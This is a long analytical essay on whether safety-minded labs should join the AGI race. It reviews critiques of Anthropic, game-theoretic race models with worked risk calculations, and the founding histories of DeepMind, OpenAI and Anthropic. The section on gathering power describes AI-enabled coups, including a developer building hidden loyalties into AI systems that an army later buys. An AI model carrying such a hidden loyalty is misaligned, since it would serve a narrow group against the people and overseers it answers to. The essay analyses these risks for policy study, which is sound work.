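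This is the "coming anyway" defence applied to a single job, and it works better for one applicant than for a whole movement. A lab can easily replace one engineer, but it would find it harder to replace hundreds, or to keep its good name if organisations that had praised it told people to stay away. Ellen makes this point himself, as he wants the whole community to withdraw its endorsement. Nobody in the exchange measures how much the labs gain from their good reputation, so the size of the harm is unknown.

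The labs' supporters also value the labs' influence on policy. Alexander writes that the companies give safety researchers money and early access to models, and might let them help draft rules. He fears that if the safety movement became hostile, AI researchers would come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. In November 2026 Amodei proposed laws that would require independent audits and limit how fast AI companies can automate their own research. But labs can also use their influence to weaken rules. Ellen says that Anthropic lobbied against parts of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

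### Gathering power in one company

Even AI that does exactly what its developers want could be dangerous if very few people control it, as *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues. Anyone seizing a country by force has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this check. A leader might make the systems loyal to himself, or a developer might build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later buys. A small group might also keep the most powerful AI abilities, such as hacking or weapons design, to itself.

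A frontier lab has the access and expertise to do all of this. Careful founders reduce the danger only while they are in charge. A race to the top increases the danger if the careful lab has to stay ahead of its competitors.

The labs reply that someone will hold this power in any case. Amodei writes that not building AI could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Critics who want to stop the labs also have to say who would be in control instead, because, as Carlsmith argues, international agreements to slow AI down might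 themselves concentrate power in whoever enforces them and decides who may continue.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that someone is certain to build AGI and that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful lab stays out of the race. If the lab joins, it has a 30% chance of being first, in which case the risk would be 10%. The average risk is then 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%, which is 3 points lower than if it had stayed out.

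But the careful lab may also make everyone less safe by speeding up the field. If its presence adds 2 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the average risk is 19% and the lab has still reduced the danger. If it adds 4, the average is 21% and the lab has increased the danger. The break-even point is 3 points, the lab's chance of being first multiplied by its safety advantage over its rivals (0.3 × 10 points). The table shows how the break-even point shifts when one assumption changes.

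| Assumption | Average risk before any added harm | Points the lab can add before it does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 17% | 3 |
| The lab's own risk is 16% instead of 10% | 18.8% | 1.2 |
| The lab has a 60% chance of being first | 14% | 6 |
| Rivals copy its methods and their risk falls to 18% | 15.6% | 4.4 |

Copying raises the limit considerably, so the result depends heavily on whether the race to the top works. A better chance of being first also raises it, but the lab probably has to move faster to get that chance, which adds to the harm. If the lab is no safer than its rivals and nobody copies it, the limit is zero. Mowshowitz says that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build powerful AI safely. The calculation also takes the rivals' behaviour as given, whereas researchers use mathematical models of a race to try to work it out.

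### Whether the talk of danger is marketing

Other critics doubt that the labs' warnings are sincere. A company that says its product might take over the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's essay for a marketing ploy, though he chooses to take Amodei at his word.

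The companies might also want regulation for selfish reasons. Safety rules cost money to follow, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That suits the leading company, because slowing everyone down makes it harder for others to catch up.

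Amodei replies that he supports exemptions for small companies. The state laws he cites, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Frazier reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the cost of regulation. Some safety advocates would accept regulatory capture if it made AI development more cautious. Alexander imagines a rule that lets only three big companies research AGI, and only very slowly. He says he would hate it as "a sort-of-libertarian" but would go along with it if nothing else worked.

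These critics are right that the labs profit from being both feared and trusted, and that a company should not write its own rules. But a warning that helps a company's business can still be true. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, before he had a company to promote. He also opposes a federal law that stops states from passing stricter ones, and weaker liability for the harm that AI companies cause. A company seeking regulatory capture would probably want both.

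The marketing critique also fits badly with the main charge. If the danger is mostly hype, a lab does little harm by speeding up AI. The two criticisms are compatible only in a milder form, in which the danger is real and the people warning about it have a financial interest in how governments respond.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Much of the argument is about factual questions that are hard to answer: whether rivals would have trained similar models within months, whether labs copy each other's safety practices, whether alignment research needs the newest models, and whether chips would pile up during a halt. People with the same values could disagree about all of these, and better evidence should bring them closer together.

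How bad delay would be depends partly on values. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people alive today, who will die anyway without a great advance in medicine. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, passed on Bostrom's remark in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

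Bostrom reaches this result by counting only the interests of people who already exist. A reader who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent could accept all his estimates and still prefer a long delay. Bostrom says in an online version of the paper that he left that perspective for future work. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues for giving the far future less weight, because nobody can predict it and people do not plan wars or medical treatment around it. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom counts, and he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

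People also differ over whether someone may do something dangerous because others would do it anyway. Under the break-even calculation, only the total risk matters, so a careful lab should take part if that lowers the total. Carlsmith describes another position, in which a developer drops out because it is unacceptable to destroy humanity oneself, even if somebody else will. Someone with this view could accept that Anthropic makes the world slightly safer and still refuse to work there.

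## Mathematical models of a race between labs

Several researchers have used game theory to study how rivals would react to a careful lab. They give each lab a goal and a choice, such as how much to spend on safety, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab could do better by changing only its own choice. Because the conclusions follow from the assumptions, a race model can show that a claim about racing is coherent, or that it depends on something its supporters had overlooked, but it cannot show that real labs behave that way.

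### Cutting precautions to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and m, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

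A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. The number m is how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If m is large, skill usually decides who wins, and a team gains little by taking risks.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

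- Its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning is worth se more to it than a win by an equally safe rival, so it gains ε × se/m.
- It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous by ε, so it loses ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = m/(ne), or s = 1 (total safety) if m/(ne) is more than 1. With m = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, which makes the risk of disaster 50%, while five teams choose s = 0.2, which raises it to 80%. Each team in a crowded race is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. With two teams, halving enmity to e = 0.5 gives s = 1 and removes the risk.

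That last result holds only while the teams know nothing. The table applies the paper's formulas with m = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When all the teams' capabilities are public, the leader's caution depends only on its lead over the second team, and it cuts precautions to stay in front when that lead is small. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 knew almost nothing about any team's capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Frontier labs now publish their systems' test scores, so they know much more about one another.

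Adding teams can make the race safer. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, then with more teams the winner is likely to be very capable and so has no need to take risks. With m = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

The model supports the charge that labs push each other into carelessness. It does not include the date on which AI arrives, so it is not evidence for or against the claim that AGI is more dangerous the sooner it comes.

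### Racing for something not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

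The model also has a critical market size. Achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm when there are fewer firms than this and a negative one when there are more, but firms race even when it is negative. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. The winner can expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, while a firm that lets a rival win can expect −60. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather be the winner. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

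Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, each can use extra computing power for safety as well as speed, and the risk of catastrophe can fall, so a government that rationed chips could do harm. Above a critical number of firms, more resources make a catastrophe more likely. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This is awkward for anyone founding a lab on safety grounds, because the new lab could itself push the number of firms past the critical level.

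If a firm promises to go slower and its rivals believe it, they need less speed to have the same chance of winning, so they can spend more on safety, and all the firms may end up better off. The promise has to be binding, because once the others have slowed down, the firm would be tempted to speed up again. By the same reasoning, a lab has an honest commercial motive for asking for regulation, distinct from regulatory capture, because a rule that binds everyone lets it be careful without losing the race.

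### Why a shared catastrophe might not deter anyone

It seems natural that a big enough danger would make everyone stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. His model has two players, and he mainly has the United States and China in mind, though he uses the heads of AI labs as examples too. One player, the leader, deploys AGI first at a cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned and produces value V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are:

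- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers to lead when the first amount is larger than the second. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels. A player will therefore deploy whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

A player that compared deploying with having no AGI at all would wait much longer, until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a player there deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If I = 10, π = 0.8 and S = 0, so that the winner gets everything, the players race once AGI is worth 12.5. If D is 100, they expect to lose by deploying until AGI is worth 37.5. Raising D to 1,000 moves this second threshold to 262.5 but leaves the first at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without delaying deployment.

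Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the harm from a nuclear war counts only against attacking. In the AGI race, a player that waits can still be harmed by the other player's mistakes.

The result depends on the assumption that waiting does not reduce the follower's risk, because the leader deploys anyway, at the same moment and with the same chance of success. If one player's restraint led the other to hold back, or gave either of them time to improve π, D would matter again. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that his own model describes a race already under way.

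But even firms in the middle of a race may be able to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a sprint. Safety knowledge advances steadily in the background, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. In one equilibrium, firms that are level both pause if they are slightly beyond what is safe, but race if they are far beyond it. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes their finding that a low risk can sustain a permanent race and a high risk rules it out. Tan's cancellation therefore depends on each player expecting its rivals to go ahead whatever it does, the belief that Carlsmith warned could be self-fulfilling.

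Better safety research does not necessarily end the race. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the risk rises in proportion to how far the technology is ahead of safety, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can advance the technology.

### Sharing the prize or paying for the damage

Tan's thresholds suggest two remedies. One is to give the loser a share of the winnings so that firms have less reason to hurry, for example through a windfall clause, an agreement to share exceptional profits from AI. With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, the loser would need 40% of the value for the players to wait as long as their joint interest requires. With D = 1,000, it would need about 49%.

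The other remedy is to require the leader alone to post collateral before deployment, which it would lose if it deployed without independent safety certification. Since the follower would pay nothing, this cost would not cancel out. To remove the suicide region completely, the collateral would have to be 2D, the damage to both players. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the damage from global ruin, but a smaller sum would still raise the threshold. He expects a limited AI disaster to change little, because the winner would still take everything.

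How much the loser gets is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a split among analysts of international relations. Some think the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the world, while others expect espionage to eliminate its lead or countermeasures to reduce it. The loser's share matters a great deal in Tan's model. If the follower could count on 30% of the value without any agreement, the players in the example would hold off until AGI was worth about 31 instead of 12.5. If the model is right, a lab leader who tells the public that whoever comes first will control the future is helping to make the race worse.

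### One more careful lab

Armstrong and colleagues consider only teams with the same motives, but their payoffs can also describe a team that always chooses total safety. With m = 1 and e = 1 again, and no team knowing any capability, two ordinary teams produce a 50% risk, and a third ordinary team would raise it to 67%. If the third team always chooses total safety instead, it wins less than 4% of the time, because the others outrun it. The ordinary teams cut their safety slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48, and the total risk stays at almost exactly 50%.

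If the careful team instead replaces one of the ordinary teams, the remaining team has a single slow opponent. It no longer needs to gamble, so it raises its safety to 0.82, and the risk falls to about 12%. In this model, a careful lab greatly reduces the risk if it replaces a less careful one, but barely reduces it if it joins as an additional competitor. A new lab founded while the old ones carry on is an additional competitor, unless it takes staff, money or customers that would otherwise have strengthened a less careful lab.

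Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the entry of a cautious public project can improve matters in some circumstances, partly because it encourages private firms to be more careful. Such a project would not have to win customers, while a private lab that depends on investors may find it harder to convince rivals that it will stay slow.

Gan comes closest to quantifying one lab's restraint. His model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research, with the safety share fixed at 5%. The labs compete for a commercial prize that early arrivals are more likely to win, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

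A lab in this race has two reasons to go faster than the labs would choose as a group. It counts only its own share of the damage it might cause, and it hopes to take the prize from the others. Gan measures the effect by the smallest reduction in danger for which a lab would delay another month. Labs that decide together would delay for a reduction of 0.25% a month, the rate at which they discount future profits. Three labs that decide separately would require a reduction of 8.3%. Of that, 0.75 percentage points come from discounting and from each lab ignoring the harm to the others, and about 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

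In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs put half their computing power into capabilities research, get through the period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule binding all three, they would almost stop this research, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. If only one lab adopts that pace, the other two reduce capabilities research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk then falls to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring.

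This substantial drop in risk comes from an existing lab slowing down. Two racing labs alone face a 53% risk in Gan's model, so adding a third that hardly moves does not make the race safer. The comparison is rough, because Gan adjusts how much danger each lab contributes when the number of labs changes, but it agrees with the older model's result for the careful third team.

Gan also finds that rivals do not always slow down when one lab shows a small amount of restraint. They slow only if the prize is large enough compared with what a lab would be worth without it. With three labs, it has to be more than three times as large. If it is smaller, the rivals see an opportunity and speed up. The benefit of a credible promise therefore holds only in some markets. Gan's main scenario is exactly on the boundary between the two cases, though a large cut by one lab still slows the others there.

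Gan's figures give some support to Amodei's hope for a race to the top. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk in the racing scenario falls from 75% to 54%. The labs respond to the lower danger by raising capabilities research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which cancels some of the benefit. In a separate test, Gan makes safety research 25% more productive. The risk would fall to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed, but they speed up, and it falls only to 66%. Better safety methods still reduce the risk, but much less than a common limit on speed does.

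A lab's confidence in its own carefulness can also make it hurry. Suppose a lab in Tan's model believes it has a 90% chance of building aligned AGI and its rival has only an 80% chance. If the cost of a catastrophe, D, is 100, going first is worth an extra 10 to the lab, which is D multiplied by the difference in safety. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It rises with D, so a lab that fears a catastrophe more will act sooner. If deployment costs 10, the premium covers the whole cost, and the lab would go first even if AGI had no commercial value.

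If the lab is right about itself and its rival, and the rival is about to deploy, going first reduces the risk from 20% to 10%. This is the most favourable case for the labs' "calculated bet". But two labs can each believe they are the safer one, in which case at least one must be wrong, and both have a reason to cut short the research that would have made them safer.

### Whether labs should know more about each other

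The models lead to different conclusions about transparency because the labs in them have different chances to react. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their precautions once. They can use information only to judge whether they need to take risks, so it never makes them safer than knowing nothing would. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond as the race goes on, and each needs to know that the other is still pausing. According to Gan, hidden capabilities make restraint harder for these firms to sustain. Tan expects good monitoring to make the race less intense while the rivals are far from AGI but more intense near the end, when a player that can see it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system.

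Publishing research has a different effect from publishing the score. If every lab immediately published its capabilities research, none could get ahead, and Gan calculates that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. This would surprise critics who blame labs for spreading ideas. But it requires labs to publish everything immediately, because a delay gives the publishing lab a head start and private research restarts the race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings without showing the same restraint.

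### When going faster lowers the total risk

Not every model implies that a faster lab is more dangerous. Gan separates the danger of taking each step towards more capable AI from the danger of keeping an AI of a given capability in use. The second danger builds up every month, so a slow developer is exposed to it for longer. If people learned nothing about safety in the extra months, going slowly would only add to the risk, and even a rule common to all the labs would not slow them down. The case for delay therefore depends on how much people learn about safety during it.

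*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a general version of this trade-off, for science as a whole. Faster science brings dangerous technologies sooner, which lengthens the period when people could destroy themselves. But better science may also lower the risk in every later year. The paper shows that the total risk falls if this permanent improvement outweighs the extra time in danger. In one example, a programme speeds up science by a year and cuts the annual risk of extinction by 0.26% of its previous level. Since 1/0.0026 is about 385, the programme would reduce the total risk only if the dangerous period were going to last roughly 385 years or more.

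Speed might also help if superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out the argument that if superintelligence comes late, humanity must first survive threats such as engineered pandemics and then face the risk from AI as well. Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, it puts those other man-made risks at about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly, 8% a century is 0.08 percentage points a year, so bringing superintelligence forward by a year could reduce the total risk by at most about that much. If a year of safety research would cut the risk from AI from 10% to 9.9%, waiting would be slightly better.

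Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a case in which the risk of extinction rises as AI makes people richer. If extra wealth quickly loses its value to people who already have plenty, a planner acting for society would accept hardly any risk, however much faster the economy grew. If it loses value slowly, the planner would accept a much larger risk in return for rapid growth.

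### Inputs that nobody has measured

The numbers in these models are mostly assumptions. Nobody has measured enmity between labs or how much speed a lab gains by dropping a precaution. Tan says that nobody can observe the harm a catastrophe would do or the chance that an AGI will turn out aligned.

Gan calls his figures illustrative, though they look more precise because he fits his model to a detailed scenario. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities research, then works out how strong the contest must be to produce that figure. His finding that the contest accounts for most of the pressure to race therefore partly reflects his assumptions. When he lowers the risk at full speed from 75% to 25%, the contest explains 44% of the difference in risk between racing and a common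 rule, down from 65%. If the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, leads labs to spend the half he assumed.

Some of the unknown numbers affect only the size of the danger, while others determine whether a careful lab helps or harms. The most important of these are how much safety knowledge a month's delay adds, how much of the prize goes to the labs that come second, and how rivals react when one lab slows down. Researchers could in principle study rivals' reactions by tracking how labs divide their computing power before and after a rival changes pace. None of these race models uses such data.

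## The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as test cases

The histories of the frontier labs provide some evidence of how rivals react to each other, starting with why the labs were founded. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that people worried about AI safety had founded the best AI companies for the sake of safety. If he is right, fear of AGI helped create the competing labs that people worried about AGI now fear. Outsiders can check much of this story against the founders' emails and statements, but they cannot see what would have happened if the founders had acted differently.

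### From the Singularity Institute to DeepMind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI, as the institute has called itself since 2013, says that its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky realised that such a system might not share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. The change was under way by June 2001, when *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need. Yudkowsky was still describing how to build such an AI, but the institute never built one. It now wants AI development to stop altogether until someone solves the alignment problem.

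The institute's conference probably sped up AI more than its research did. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, records that the investor Peter Thiel paid for an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted. Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing for DeepMind, which Hassabis founded in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg, who ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence.

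Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime funder of AI safety work, also invested in DeepMind, though people sometimes exaggerate his role. In *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, an online exchange about that claim, Tallinn says he missed the first funding round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Alexander guesses that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the best researchers in one place, under leaders who cared about safety and could take their time. Hassabis has said that as superintelligence came close, he would want to stop improving the systems and have the world's best mathematicians analyse them in detail. That plan works only if nobody else is close behind. *Book review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says Hassabis sees himself as a pure scientist but also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science-fiction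 novel whose decisions settle a war between two intelligent species. These aims may have conflicted, because he would have to be in front to make the decisive choice himself, while a pure scientist could let someone else go first.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders had asked for an ethics and safety board to oversee the technology and for a ban on its military use. These terms did not give DeepMind lasting independence. Google never published the board's membership, and in 2021 it ended years of talks over DeepMind's request for more legal autonomy.

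DeepMind's safety arrangements may have helped to start OpenAI. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, hosted a meeting of its outside safety advisers at SpaceX in 2015. According to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, Musk left convinced that Google did not intend to limit AI.

Large companies were already spending heavily on neural networks for commercial reasons. Google had started Google Brain in 2011 and Facebook had opened an AI lab in 2013. The Chinese search company Baidu gave the researcher Andrew Ng a budget of $100 million, and Big Technology (2025) reports that Dario Amodei took his first job in AI there in November 2014.

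### OpenAI and the fear of Google

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the founders' emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and two blog posts OpenAI published in reply. In the earliest, from 25 May 2015, Sam Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Altman, who at the time ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, suggested that it begin a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose results would belong to the world through a non-profit.

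Altman wrote about safety from the beginning too. In June he called it a "first-class requirement", and in November he proposed a bylaw requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Alexander quotes him as saying publicly that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

In the emails released from 2015, nobody discusses whether a second lab would make DeepMind hurry. But the two labs were competing for staff before OpenAI had announced itself. On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. He asked to raise their pay, and OpenAI added $100,000 a year to the $175,000 it had first offered each member of the founding team. Musk had also insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding because $100 million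 would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI raised much less than $1 billion as a non-profit. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) gives OpenAI's own figures for that period as less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He believed it wanted one mind to rule the world. He told Greg Brockman, his OpenAI co-founder, to pay whatever it took to hire the best people, and he wanted the staff to feel a strong sense of urgency.

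Someone had warned him a month earlier that OpenAI might be making the world more dangerous. The sender, whose name is redacted in the court documents, objected to the plan to give AI research away and attached an essay from Alexander's earlier blog. In it, Alexander argued that if AI could suddenly become very powerful, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk answered, "Yup."

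Then the cost of competing rose. Sutskever explained in June 2017 that big computer clusters had once let companies run more experiments than universities, but not larger ones, so a small lab could keep up. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, and a lab now needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware to be competitive. A month later he estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips on which labs train neural networks. OpenAI had 600. He wanted OpenAI to have 5,000 as soon as possible, to produce the best AI results in the world every year and, in time, to gain "an overwhelming hardware advantage". OpenAI says it realised that year that it would need billions of dollars to build AGI.

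By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run Tesla's AI work, agreed. He wrote that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and apply it at a much larger scale. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would fund it.

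Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI instead, from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, with its own chips and an enormous data centre. In the same email he wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race to the finish. OpenAI included a version of this idea in its Charter that April. Musk, who had left the board in February, told the others in December that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, capping the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in.

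The emails give good evidence that DeepMind and Google hurried OpenAI. Each time the founders compared themselves with Google, they concluded that they needed more money, more chips or better-paid staff. There is much less evidence from these years that OpenAI hurried Google. DeepMind fought to keep its recruits, and Sutskever reported in July 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to train simulated figures to run and jump. Brockman also believed that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body for responsible AI, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". If he was right, the rivalry also produced a safety organisation, but he was guessing at a competitor's motives.

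### What the emails can prove about motive

Sutskever and Brockman sent the most revealing email to Musk and Altman in September 2017, when the four were negotiating over a for-profit company. They told Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI. They wrote that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create one, so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. They asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had affected their own decisions. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

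Fear that a rival would control AGI clearly motivated these four men, since they wrote about it privately and at length, but so did ambition and money. Their fear was largely about who would control AGI. Someone who mainly feared that AGI would escape everyone's control would have had less reason to found a competitor.

The collection is a biased sample. OpenAI chose emails for its blog posts to show that Musk had supported a for-profit company, and most of the others became public as evidence in his lawsuit against OpenAI. One reader of the archive pointed out that powerful people also tend to discuss delicate matters by phone. Another replied that Musk and Altman had both read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, met him in 2015 and evidently talked the subject over at length. The founders may well have discussed whether they would provoke DeepMind but not written it down.

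Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning OpenAI from a charity into a money-making business, but his lawsuit did not settle whether they had kept to their original purpose. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors in Oakland took two hours to decide that he had sued too late (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). They did not rule on the merits. The jury was only advisory (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk called this a technicality and said he would appeal (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

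### Anthropic's departure and its early restraint

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started their company in 2021. Mint describes them as defectors who were uneasy about OpenAI's approach to safety. Amodei has since denied that they left over Microsoft's investment or selling AI as such. He says arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

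Amodei's vision included building powerful AI, and he had led the work on GPT-3. He told Big Technology that he gets "really angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down. His father died of a disease that soon became curable, which gives him a personal reason to care about the harm delay can do. Anthropic is therefore a case of people who feared careless AI development and also wanted the technology soon.

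Worry about AGI made the most obvious difference to Anthropic's funding. Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million, in 2021. A second round raised $580 million in 2022. Alexander says that Anthropic's safety pitch won most of this money from rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping movements in which concern about AI is common. The largest investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. Many of these people would have had no special reason to back an ordinary AI start-up. Their money helped Anthropic reach the frontier, and Google and Amazon later invested billions more. Big Technology reports that Anthropic's annualized sales rose from nothing in 2021 to nearly $4.5 billion by July 2025.

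Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but initially kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic explained that it wanted to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and that it had begun to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Claude came out in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, which is the best-documented example of the sacrifices Amodei says the company has made.

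Critics say Anthropic also promised never to advance the frontier, and that it broke this promise in March 2024 by releasing Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than OpenAI's GPT-4 on most common tests. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said Amodei had given him the impression that the company would not advance the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen said he understood from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would train frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for others to raise the standard.

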